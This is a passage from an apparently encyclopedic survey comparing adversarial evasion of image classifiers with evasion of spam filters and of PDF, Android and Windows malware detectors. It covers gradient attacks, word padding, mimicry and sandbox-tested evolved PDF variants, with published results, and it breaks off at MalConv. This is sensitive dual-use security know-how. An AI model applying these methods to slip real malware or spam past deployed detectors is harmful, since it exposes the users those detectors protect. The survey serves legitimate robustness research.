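# Adversarial attacks on malware detectors and text classifiers compared with attacks on images

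## What an attacker may change in an image, a program and a text

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs, emails into spam and wanted mail, or files into malicious and harmless ones. Most modern classifiers learn from labelled examples. They turn the input into numbers, compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the classifier assigns the wrong class while the true class stays the same. The usual illustration is a photograph of a cat with faint noise added, which a classifier labels "dog" but people still recognise as a cat. Security researchers call an attack evasion when the altered input is malicious, the classifier labels it harmless, and the attacker acts while the classifier is in use, without touching the training data. For example,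 a spammer may respell a few words so that a message reaches the inbox.

Researchers were already studying attacks on spam filters in 2004, but adversarial attacks became a large field only after 2013, when work on neural networks showed that image classifiers fail on changes too small to see. Images suit this kind of attack unusually well because every pixel is a number that can be changed slightly. Programs and sentences consist of symbols, and changing one symbol may crash the program or reverse the sentence's meaning. Researchers have disagreed for two decades about whether this makes programs and text harder or easier to attack than images.

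### What the attacker controls and knows

The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the attacker is allowed to submit. For images, researchers usually fix a cap, written ε, and allow every image whose pixel values each differ from the original by at most ε. On a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1, a common cap is 8/255, so a pixel at 0.500 may end up anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531. For a text, the set might contain every version with at most five words replaced by synonyms. For malware, it might contain every altered program that still does the damage. A claim that a classifier is robust means little unless it specifies the set, because the same classifier can withstand one set and fail completely on another.

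Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, for example after downloading a detector and inspecting all its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, such as the "malicious" or "harmless" label a scanning service returns for an uploaded file.

Full knowledge of the model helps an attacker mainly because it gives access to the gradient, which lists how fast the model's score changes as each input number changes. If raising one pixel by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.02, that pixel's entry in the gradient is 2. The attacker can compute the entries for all pixels at once instead of testing each pixel separately.

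A model processes a text or a program as a sequence of tokens, which may be bytes, characters, words or parts of words. Depending on the model, "unhappy" is one token, two ("un" and "happy") or seven (one per letter). The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. A toy model might store "good" as (0.9, 0.2) and "awful" as (−0.8, 0.1).

Many malware detectors convert a program into a list of features before classifying it. A detector for phone apps might record whether an app asks to read contacts, send text messages or use the camera, and represent the app as a list such as (1, 1, 0). Such lists make up the feature space, while working apps and readable texts belong to the problem space. Changing the second entry from 1 to 0 is easy, but building an app that matches the new list may be impossible if the malware makes money by sending text messages.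 Finding a real object whose features match a chosen list is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem. It hardly arises for digital images, because a list of pixel values is already an image.

### The sign attack and its iterated form

The simplest attack on images takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method:

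$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image, y its true label and θ the model's internal parameters. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the true label, and its gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which J changes with each pixel. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate. If three pixels have values of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90 and rates of +0.4, −0.01 and +2.0, an attack with a cap of 0.03 changes the values to 0.53, 0.17 and 0.93. Even the second pixel, which barely affects J, moves by the full cap, because the cap applies to each pixel separately and changing one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

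On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues capped the change to each pixel at 0.25. A shallow classifier misread 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a strong design at the time, misread 89.4% and assigned its wrong answers an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but people still read the digits without difficulty because nearly every pixel is either full ink or blank. A much smaller cap of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, was enough to change the label that a large network gave a photograph.

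Projected gradient descent repeats the step and corrects the course each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The attacker computes a new gradient at the current image xₜ and takes a step of size α, smaller than the cap. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point of the perturbation set S. For a per-pixel cap, this means setting any pixel beyond its limit back to that limit. With a cap of 0.03 and steps of 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and moves up four times would reach 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name. The attacker recomputes the gradient at each step because it changes as the image changes, so the best direction at the start may be a poor one halfway.

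The method is still standard. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its models with 20 and with 100 steps, each a tenth of the cap. Twenty such steps cover twice the distance from the original to the edge of the set, so the search can reach the edge and turn back. Defenders use the same attack for adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs alongside or instead of the originals. Each step makes this training slower. The models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, were trained on three-step attacks and tested on 100-step attacks. Shortly before the sign attack, Christian Szegedy and colleagues had trained networks on a mixture of altered and clean inputs, but their way of finding altered inputs was too slow for regular use. The sign attack made such training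 practical. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on sign-attacked digits, its error on such digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

### Why small changes add up in an image

The effect is easy to calculate for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, each change raises the score by ε times the absolute value of the weight. With n inputs and an average absolute weight m, the score rises by εmn. This total grows with n even though the cap ε stays fixed, so Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a plain linear model has adversarial examples once it has enough inputs.

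A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. Moving each input by 8/255 in the direction that raises a linear score increases the score by about 4,700 times the average absolute weight. If the weights are all of similar size, moving each input up or down at random by the same amount typically shifts the score by only about 12 times the average absolute weight, because most of the changes cancel.

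If a linear model scores a 50-word text by adding up one weight per word, an attacker who may swap five words changes the score by the sum of five weight differences, new word minus old. If all the words had weights of average size, the attacker could gain at most ten average weights, by replacing five positive words with negative ones. Real word weights are uneven, which helps the attacker somewhat, but the words with large weights tend to be those that determine the true answer. In a classifier of film reviews, "superb" might have a weight of +4 and "awful" −4, but swapping one for the other changes the review's opinion. Replacing "superb" with "impressive", at +1.5, keeps the opinion roughly intact and gains 2.5.

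Finding the best five swaps in this linear model is easy. The attacker finds the most useful permitted replacement at each position and keeps the five with the largest gains. The text is protected because the attacker can change so few positions; discreteness alone does not make the search hard. In a neural network, the effect of one swap depends on the other words, so choosing each swap separately may not find the best five. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five positions out of 50, and with ten candidate words at each position, there are about 212 billion possible altered texts.

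It is now less clear how well the linear argument explains real networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as the generally accepted explanation but disputed it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption, that a network behaves linearly in the region around an input. The networks in the test consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the original image and its sign-attacked version lay on different pieces. The line between them also crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The argument's arithmetic holds for linear scores, but it does not fully explain why the sign attack works on networks.

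### How well image classifiers resist in 2026

The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right when the attacker may use anything in the perturbation set. Nobody can search the whole set, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. A weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore set up a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of white-box and black-box attacks.

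In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed that leaderboard as of July 2026, when its newest model dated from 2024. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour images in ten classes, the most robust model classified 93.6% of untouched images correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones, with a cap of 8/255. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the most robust model scored 78.80% and 62.12%, with a cap of only 4/255. The best ordinary classifiers score 99.5% on untouched images from CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on those from ImageNet, so the robust models are less accurate even when no attacker is present. After a decade of work on defences, an attacker with full knowledge still defeats the best CIFAR-10 model on about one image in four.

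Both leaders use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies an already robust network to suppress small variations in its internal features. In the paper's own test on a smaller network, an attack designed around the modification did more damage than the standard attack, but most of the benefit remained. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model in first place on CIFAR-10, so the order at the top is not quite settled.

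A perfect score on attacked images may be out of reach for both people and models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a small test in which people looked at the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images, out of 10,000, that a leading model had got wrong. People also did markedly worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. Assuming they would correctly classify every image that the model did, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%. Some of the altered images evidently no longer looked like what they were, so even a cap on the change to each pixel does not always preserve the true answer.

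The per-pixel cap is also only one possible limit. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 67.8% under a per-pixel cap of 8/255. When they instead limited the sum of all changes to 12 and let the attacker distribute them freely, AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 10.3%. The per-pixel cap allows a sum of about 96 on an image of this size, so the second attacker did far more harm with an eighth of the total change by concentrating it. A word swap also makes a large change in a few places, and high scores on the image leaderboard offer little assurance against changes of that kind.

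### The case that symbols are harder to attack

A pixel value has neighbours that mean nearly the same thing, but most symbols in a program or a text do not. Changing a pixel from 116 to 117 is invisible. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, byte 116 means "jump if equal" and byte 117 means "jump if not equal", so the same change makes the program take the opposite branch. An attacker can therefore make 150,000 negligible changes to an image, but has to justify each change to a program or a sentence separately because none is negligible.

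The gradient is also much less useful for attacking text. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the result of applying an image attack to text unchanged. If the model represents each token as a row of zeros with a single one in it, a gradient step produces fractions that correspond to no valid character or word. If the attacker applies the step to the embeddings instead, the result is a point that matches no word in the vocabulary.

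Rounding to the nearest word does not repair this, as a toy example shows. Suppose "good" is (0.9, 0.2), "fine" is (0.7, 0.3), and the gradient calls for lowering both numbers. A step of 0.1 from "good" ends at (0.8, 0.1), where the nearest word is still "good", so the text does not change. A step of 0.3 ends at (0.6, −0.1), where "fine" is slightly nearer than "good" but still 0.41 away. The gradient's prediction applies to (0.6, −0.1), but the model receives "fine" at (0.7, 0.3), so the attacker has to try the word to find out whether it lowers the score.

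Researchers must also decide what counts as the same input after a change. For images, they can set a cap on the change and argue about its size. For sequences, the obvious measures count edits. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ, so "cart" and "card" are at distance 1. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another, so it also applies to sequences of different lengths, such as "cart" and "carts". Neither distance measures how much the meaning changes. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, point out that inserting the word "not" is a single edit and can negate a whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues add that readers notice changed words, and that a spelling or grammar checker may correct them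 before the text reaches the classifier. Human judges later found that many published word swaps had not kept the meaning.

The same problem is stricter for programs, which must still behave as they did before the change. No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike, so an attacker has to run the altered program to check, and this confirms its behaviour only in the runs tried. The altered program must also load, survive any cleaning the defender applies and pass as a plausible file. Malware researchers later set out these requirements as four constraints.

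For some years the results agreed with this reasoning. Guo and colleagues noted that the strongest earlier attack on BERT, a widely used language model, cut its accuracy at sorting news articles from 94.2% to 10.6%, while attacks on image models could reduce accuracy to zero on almost any task. Their own attack, which adapted gradients to text, cut the same model's accuracy to 2.5%. Part of the gap between text and image attacks had therefore come from poor search methods, and better methods could close that part.

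### The case that they are easier

All of this assumes that the attacker must start from a given input and change it as little as possible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which attackers must follow this rule. They sorted attackers by what they may submit and looked for a real product or system to match each kind.

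| What the attacker must submit | Where the attacker starts | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A change that no person can detect | A given input | None found |
| Any change that keeps the content | A given input | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | Free choice | An innocent-sounding advertisement that triggers a voice assistant |
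| Anything that carries the payload | Free choice | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Free choice | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

The first row is closest to the rules that most of the image literature followed. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that gave the attacker a random image and a small limit on how much it could be changed. They could not find a case in which a real attacker would have to stay within that limit. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match tolerate cropped edges and odd borders, so the changes can be visible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering how it looks.

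Malware authors have even more freedom, since they can write the program differently or write another one. Nobody checks whether a program's bytes resemble an earlier version, so the only fixed requirement is that the program does its work on the victim's machine. Gilmer and colleagues thought it implausible that such an author would start with a randomly chosen malicious file, let alone limit the number of features changed, as two defence papers of the time had assumed.

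The author can also use an additive attack, which removes nothing and so makes it much easier to keep the program working. Suppose a linear detector gives a file a score of 6 and raises an alarm above 0, and each harmless library function that the file lists lowers the score by 0.1. Sixty-one additions bring the score below 0, so the detector raises no alarm. As with the large image, many small changes add up because they all move the score in the same direction, but an image has a fixed number of pixels, while a program's author decides how long the program is. The 50-word text with five swaps looked safe because few words could be changed, and it would lose that protection if there were no limit on length.

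Many detectors also judge a file without running it. They read its bytes, its list of library functions or the permissions it requests, and much of what the program will do appears in none of these. An image classifier, by contrast, receives the whole image. Long before anyone attacked neural networks, virus writers were encrypting the harmful part of their programs and varying the routine that decrypts it, so that each copy looked different on disk but behaved the same in memory. With these detectors, the gap between feature space and problem space helps the attacker, who may change anything the features miss, and may change the features themselves wherever the program's purpose does not depend on them.

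The small cap understates the danger for images as well. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence on MNIST by making large changes to the background pixels only, which left each digit legible. The defended model misclassified every altered image. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and without any knowledge of how it worked. They also noted that an attacker who can choose any input can submit unaltered images until the model misclassifies one. A defence that raises the ordinary error rate helps that attacker, and robust models still make more errors on unaltered images. The 2026 leader on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6.4% of them, against 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

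Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who had devised the sign attack, disagreed on this last point in a separate passage. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. The sign attack directly finds inputs that most undefended networks misclassify, however rare such inputs are among all possible images. That is a fair reason to keep studying small changes, though malware authors need not keep to the cap.

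Gilmer and colleagues write that companies often deploy statistical malware detectors knowing that a determined attacker can fool them. Companies use them against unsophisticated attackers who rely on known malware families, or to send suspicious files to the right analyst. The paper says a detector that makes mistakes can still be worth having if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

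## Spam filters and PDF detectors, 2004 to 2016

The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the first work on adversarial attacks to 2004, rather than to the 2014 work on images that is commonly seen as the start of the field. The early targets were spam filters and, later, detectors of malicious PDF documents. The field therefore began with discrete symbols, and their discreteness did not seem like much of an obstacle because spammers could simply add words.

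### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, and it loses most by discarding a wanted email. The spammer gains when spam gets through but loses a little with every change to the message. In the experiments, a delivered spam message was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted one, so the spammer would add up to 20 words to get a message through and would send it unaltered if it needed more. The spammer's gains and losses therefore set the limit on changes.

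The filter was naive Bayes, the standard design for spam at the time. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and adds the pieces up:

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{wanted})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(w_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_i \mid \text{wanted})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each further term compares how often a word wᵢ occurs in spam and in wanted mail.

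A toy example with base-2 logarithms shows the weakness. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is 0. A message contains "pills", which is 16 times as common in spam as in wanted mail (+4), "cheap", which is four times as common (+2), and "order", which is twice as common (+1). The score is 7, so the odds are 128 to 1 that the message is spam. The spammer then adds "meeting" and "attached", each eight times as common in wanted mail as in spam (−3 each), and "minutes", which is four times as common (−2). The score drops to −1, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that the message is wanted. The filter still counts "pills", "cheap" and "order" in full, but the harmless words outweigh them.

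When some changes take more effort than others, the spammer needs the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the least total effort. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but Dalvi and colleagues found a fast approximate solution. If every added word takes the same effort, the spammer just starts with the words that lower the score most.

Dalvi and colleagues adapted a spam filter to anticipate this strategy. For each incoming message, it estimates how likely it is that a spammer produced the message by disguising another one. They tested it on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 wanted messages and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add 20 words. The adapted filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary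 filter missed 408 and the adapted one 164. Synonym replacement probably did less damage because a word has only a few synonyms, while a spammer who adds words can choose from the whole vocabulary.

These results assume that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the filter's word weights but doesn't know that the filter has adapted. When both sides kept responding to each other, the game in which the spammer adds words never settled. The filter stopped treating overused words as harmless, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

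### Finding harmless words without seeing the filter

Real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption of full knowledge unrealistic and showed how an attacker can learn enough about a linear classifier to attack it by sending it test inputs. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured how much this knowledge helps a spammer. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. Both filters add up word weights, but maximum entropy training sets them to separate the training messages as well as possible. The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

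| How the spammer finds words | Test messages sent (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public word counts | None | 112 | 149 |
| Tests words and keeps any that help | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Tests words and keeps the best | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

The best guesses for words to add to spam were those common in ordinary English texts but rare in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their messages with them. To test a word, the attacker adds it to a message that the filter only just rejects and checks whether the filter then accepts it.

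When nobody attacked it, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it was easier to defeat by testing because it gave a few words very large weights. Adding its single most harmless word provided 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked message through, against 13% for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek calculated the numbers of words from the filters' weights and did not examine whether recipients would still respond to padded spam. This omission matters less than it would if words were replaced, because padding leaves the sales pitch intact.

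The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining. After retraining on padded spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the test messages used words from the same lists as the new training messages, so the experiment did not cover a spammer who looks for new words. Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find such words.

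The same weakness persists in malware detectors more than twenty years later. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) note that many current detectors still represent a program as an unordered collection of features, much as the early filters represented an email as a collection of words. Linear detectors and simple neural networks begin by summing a contribution from each feature, so padding works on them too. A monotone classifier prevents this because adding a feature can never lower its malice score.

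### One gradient method for digits and PDFs

Early work on evasion dealt mainly with linear classifiers and close relatives of them. There was some reason to think that more complex detectors would hold up better. The designers of Hidost, a PDF detector with a curved decision boundary, reported that the strongest disguise they could think of raised the number of missed files from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits a 2013 study with the first evidence that such non-linear detectors can also fail. In that study, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) applied one gradient method to pictures of digits and to malicious PDFs. The attacker solves:

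$$\min_x \; \hat g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right) \quad \text{subject to } d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max}$$

Here x₀ is the original sample, x is the altered one, and ĝ is the malice score or the attacker's estimate of it. The distance d between x₀ and x may not exceed d_max. The sum runs over n known harmless samples xᵢ. The function k is large when x is close to xᵢ, and h sets how quickly k falls with distance. In the PDF experiment, h was 10, so an identical harmless sample contributed 1 to the sum, one 10 keywords away contributed about 0.37, and one 50 keywords away contributed less than 0.01. Subtracting the sum therefore favours an x close to harmless samples, and λ sets how strongly.

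An attacker who only tries to lower the detector's score can get stuck. Far from the decision boundary, a neural network's score may be almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and gives no useful direction. The search may also drift into a region without training samples, where the attacker's estimate of the score is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term they called the mimicry component, which makes the altered sample imitate harmless ones.

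The attack on digit images could make each pixel lighter or darker. In the PDF attack, each feature counted how often a certain keyword appeared in the file. Removing an object can break a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the researchers allowed the counts only to rise (x₀ ≤ x). The counts must also be whole numbers, so at each step the method chooses the permitted change that best matches the direction of the gradient. If removing one keyword would lower the score most, the method adds another keyword instead.

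As an illustration, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 100 images of digits and altered a "3" until the classifier labelled it "7". They capped the total change at 2.5% of the maximum possible for an image of that size. The altered digit fooled the classifier even without the mimicry term, though it only faintly resembled a 7. Adding the term made it look like a mixture of the two digits.

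The PDF experiment used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and about 100 keywords. Each detector's threshold allowed false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords almost always evaded a linear detector. A non-linear support vector machine, which draws a curved boundary between the classes, was somewhat harder to evade. Most attacks on neural networks failed until the researchers added the mimicry term, which gave the search a direction to follow where the detector's score was flat. Attackers who trained their own copy of the detector on 100 files did only slightly worse than those with full knowledge of the detector.

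The same method worked on both kinds of input, even though the PDF attacker could change each feature in only one direction. But the PDF attacker had more room to imitate the other class, because a PDF with the keyword counts of a harmless document can still carry its exploit, while a 3 that looks partly like a 7 may no longer have a clear true answer.

Biggio and colleagues altered lists of keyword counts but did not build PDF files with those counts. They argued that building the files would be straightforward for such simple features, but noted that with more complex features it is hard to construct a file that matches the altered values, which is known as the inverse feature-mapping problem.

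### From keyword counts to working files

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) used real files to attack PDFrate, a free online service that scored uploaded PDFs. The score was the share of its 1,000 decision trees that classified the file as malicious. PDFrate used 202 features, such as file size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name, and its designers had publicly described 135 of them. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 features freely and raise another 33. They inserted text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate scanned, which changed the features without changing how the document behaved.

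The attackers started with 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training, nearly all of which scored 100%. One attack copied the features of a harmless file as closely as possible. The other used the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues. PDFrate's decision trees have no usable gradient, so the attackers trained a support vector machine as a stand-in and attacked that. Knowing only the features, they cut the median score to about 33%. When they also knew the training files and the type of classifier, the score fell only slightly further, to about 28%. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

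Changing real files was also harder than changing lists of numbers. For one file, the gradient method computed a size of −426,760 bytes. Other features depended on each other, so a longer author's name, for example, also changed the file size and the relative positions of objects. Šrndić and Laskov made the changes that were possible and hoped to land near the target. This was good enough for their own attacks, but not for one that PDFrate's designers had warned of, in which the attacker gives the most important features values typical of harmless files. That attack worked very well on lists of numbers but had little effect with real files, because Šrndić and Laskov could change only five of the top ten features and the changes disturbed other features.

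The designers added examples of the expected attack to the training data as a defence. This worked against that attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% against a different one. The adapted spam filter of 2004 also relied on guessing the attacker's strategy correctly.

Inserting text that PDF readers skip exploits a fixable flaw in how one detector reads files. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, looked for a method that needed no such flaw. They also thought that researchers had underestimated attackers by assuming they could only add material. Their program evolved PDFs by making random variants of a malicious file, keeping those the detector scored as least malicious, and altering them again. It altered files by deleting objects, inserting objects from harmless PDFs, or replacing existing objects with harmless ones. The attack was black-box, but it needed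 the detector's exact score for every variant.

Random changes break many files, so each variant also had to pass a test in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine. The sandbox opened the file in an old version of Adobe's PDF reader and recorded which internet addresses the malware tried to contact. A variant counted as working only if it behaved like the original.

The researchers began with 10,980 malicious files and kept 500 that both target detectors caught and whose behaviour the sandbox could reproduce. The targets were a local copy of PDFrate and Hidost, which had seemed so hard to fool. The program evaded both detectors with all 500 files. It found 16,985 working variants against PDFrate in under six days on one desktop computer, and 2,859 against Hidost in about two. Running variants in the sandbox, a step that image attackers do not need, took most of that time.

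Adding features was often enough to evade detection. Of the variants that evaded Hidost, 761 only added features, 21 only removed them and 2,077 did both. A single inserted page got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In one case, inserted pages raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70, which helped cut the score from 0.998 to 0.43. Most malicious training files contained no fonts, since an exploit needs no visible text, so PDFrate had learned to associate missing fonts with malware. Xu and colleagues concluded that both detectors relied on habits of malware authors that had little to do with the harm itself.

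*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on the evasive files in a follow-up study raised the false alarm rate to as high as 85%.

By 2016, researchers knew that attackers could evade filters and detectors just by adding material, even without access to their internals. But each attack depended on the format of its target. Attackers could not use lists of harmless words against a detector that reads the structure of a PDF, or swap PDF objects to evade one that reads phone apps. Xu and colleagues expected their search to work on other kinds of malware, but each format would first need its own set of suitable changes and a test that the altered program still worked. The sign attack on images needed neither and worked on any image classifier with a usable gradient.

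## Gradient attacks on Android features and raw bytes, 2016 to 2019

Once malware detectors were neural networks, attackers could compute their gradients as easily as those of an image classifier. The gradients were harder to use, because they estimate the effect of small changes, and programs can only be changed in discrete steps, such as adding a feature or replacing a byte. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers worked on this problem first with yes/no features of Android apps and then with the raw bytes of Windows programs.

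### Adding features to Android apps

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) trained their own neural networks to detect malware for *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, because they knew of no public detector of the kind they wanted to attack. They used DREBIN, a collection of 123,453 harmless Android apps and 5,560 malicious ones. Each app is described by 545,333 yes/no features, such as whether it requests the camera or contains a certain web address. An average app has only 48 of these features. The networks classified 93% to 99% of the apps correctly, depending on their size and training.

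Every change to a binary feature has size 1, so capping the size of each change, as is done for pixels, makes no sense. Grosse and colleagues instead allowed at most 20 changes per app. To keep the malware working, they only added features, and only of the kinds that an app declares in its manifest, a file listing its components and the permissions it requests. An extra declaration doesn't interfere with the app's code.

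The attack adapts an earlier one on images. The attacker computes how fast the "harmless" score rises with each feature, then adds the feature with the highest rate among those that the app lacks and the attacker is allowed to add. The attacker recomputes the rates after each addition and repeats the process. The attack ends when the network classifies the app as harmless, when it reaches the limit on additions, or when no remaining addition is expected to raise the score.

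The new gradient matters because features interact. Suppose three absent features have rates of +0.30, +0.25 and +0.10, and the first two are permissions that games usually request together. After the attacker adds the first, the second may give the network little new information, and its rate may fall to +0.02. The third is then the better choice, although its rate was the lowest at the start.

Grosse and colleagues attacked 35 networks. Between 35% and 84% of the malware each network had detected then passed as harmless, and for most networks the share was between 60% and 80%. The attack added an average of 10 to 18 features. The original attack had succeeded on 97% of images of digits, and Grosse and colleagues had expected malware to be harder. But part of the gap may come from their limit of 20 added features, which they chose so that an altered app would still have a typical number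 of features. A malware author could add more. However, Grosse and colleagues altered only the lists of features and did not rebuild the apps to check that they still ran.

The defences worked less well than hoped. Using fewer features should limit the attacker's options, but it also gives each remaining feature more influence. When the networks used only features from the manifest, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. Another defence, distillation, trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of the true labels. It reduced the success rate to roughly 40%, compared with about 5% in earlier work on images, and the network missed more unaltered malware. Retraining one network with 100 altered apps lowered the rate from 73% to 67%, but retraining with 250 made matters worse.

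### Training on altered programs

Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, trained a detector on altered malware from the start. They described Windows programs by which of 22,761 system functions each one lists. Their training solves a problem in two layers, which researchers had already used for images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\bar x \in S(x)} J(\theta,\bar x,y)\Big]$$

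The inner part searches the perturbation set S(x) for the altered version x̄ of a malicious program with the highest loss. S(x) contains every version that keeps all the original functions. A program with the list (1, 0, 0) has four versions: (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Each additional absent function doubles the number of versions. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower that highest loss, averaged over the training programs. Harmless programs stay unaltered because their authors don't want them to look malicious.

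Nobody can try all of these, so Al-Dujaili and colleagues approximated the inner search in four ways. Two of them allow fractional values between 0 (function absent) and 1 (function present) during the search. They take 50 steps of 0.02 along the signs of the gradient, as an image attack would, and round at the end. One rounds at a fixed threshold, and the other rounds at random, so that 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%. The remaining two methods use only whole values. One adds several promising functions per step, and the other adds one.

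Without this training, the network missed 8.1% of unaltered malware. Three of the four attacks raised the miss rate to 99.7%, as did the method of Grosse and colleagues. The attack that adds one function per step reached only 41.7%, probably because of a flaw in its search. As the paper defines it, the attack may select a function that the program already lists and must keep. This changes nothing, so the attack selects the same function at every later step.

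Training with random rounding gave the best results. The four attacks got only 5.9% to 7.0% of malware past that network, though false alarms rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. The method of Grosse and colleagues, which was not used in training, still succeeded with 35.0%. The network trained with a fixed rounding threshold did far worse against that method, which succeeded with 99.2% of malware, although the attack used in its training succeeded with only 6.4%.

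Two years later, even the best of these defences looked weak. *The Robust Malware Detection Challenge and Greedy Random Accelerated Multi-Bit Search* (Verwer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2020) describes a search that uses the gradient only to suggest which functions to add. The search adds a group of them, checks the network's actual loss on the resulting whole-valued list, and doubles the group size if the loss went up or halves it if not. Against a network trained with random rounding, the rounding attack succeeded with 8.0% of malware, while three versions of the new search succeeded with 42% to 64%. Gradients at fractional points can poorly predict the loss on nearby whole-valued lists, so the network had trained on poor attacks and part of its apparent robustness came from rounding. Training on one of the new searches held the success rate to 16% or less against every attack in that comparison.

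### A network that reads the whole file

All these detectors depend on features that someone had to design and extract. This takes a lot of work for malware, which often breaks the rules of its file format. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduced MalConv, a network that directly reads up to about two million bytes of a Windows program.

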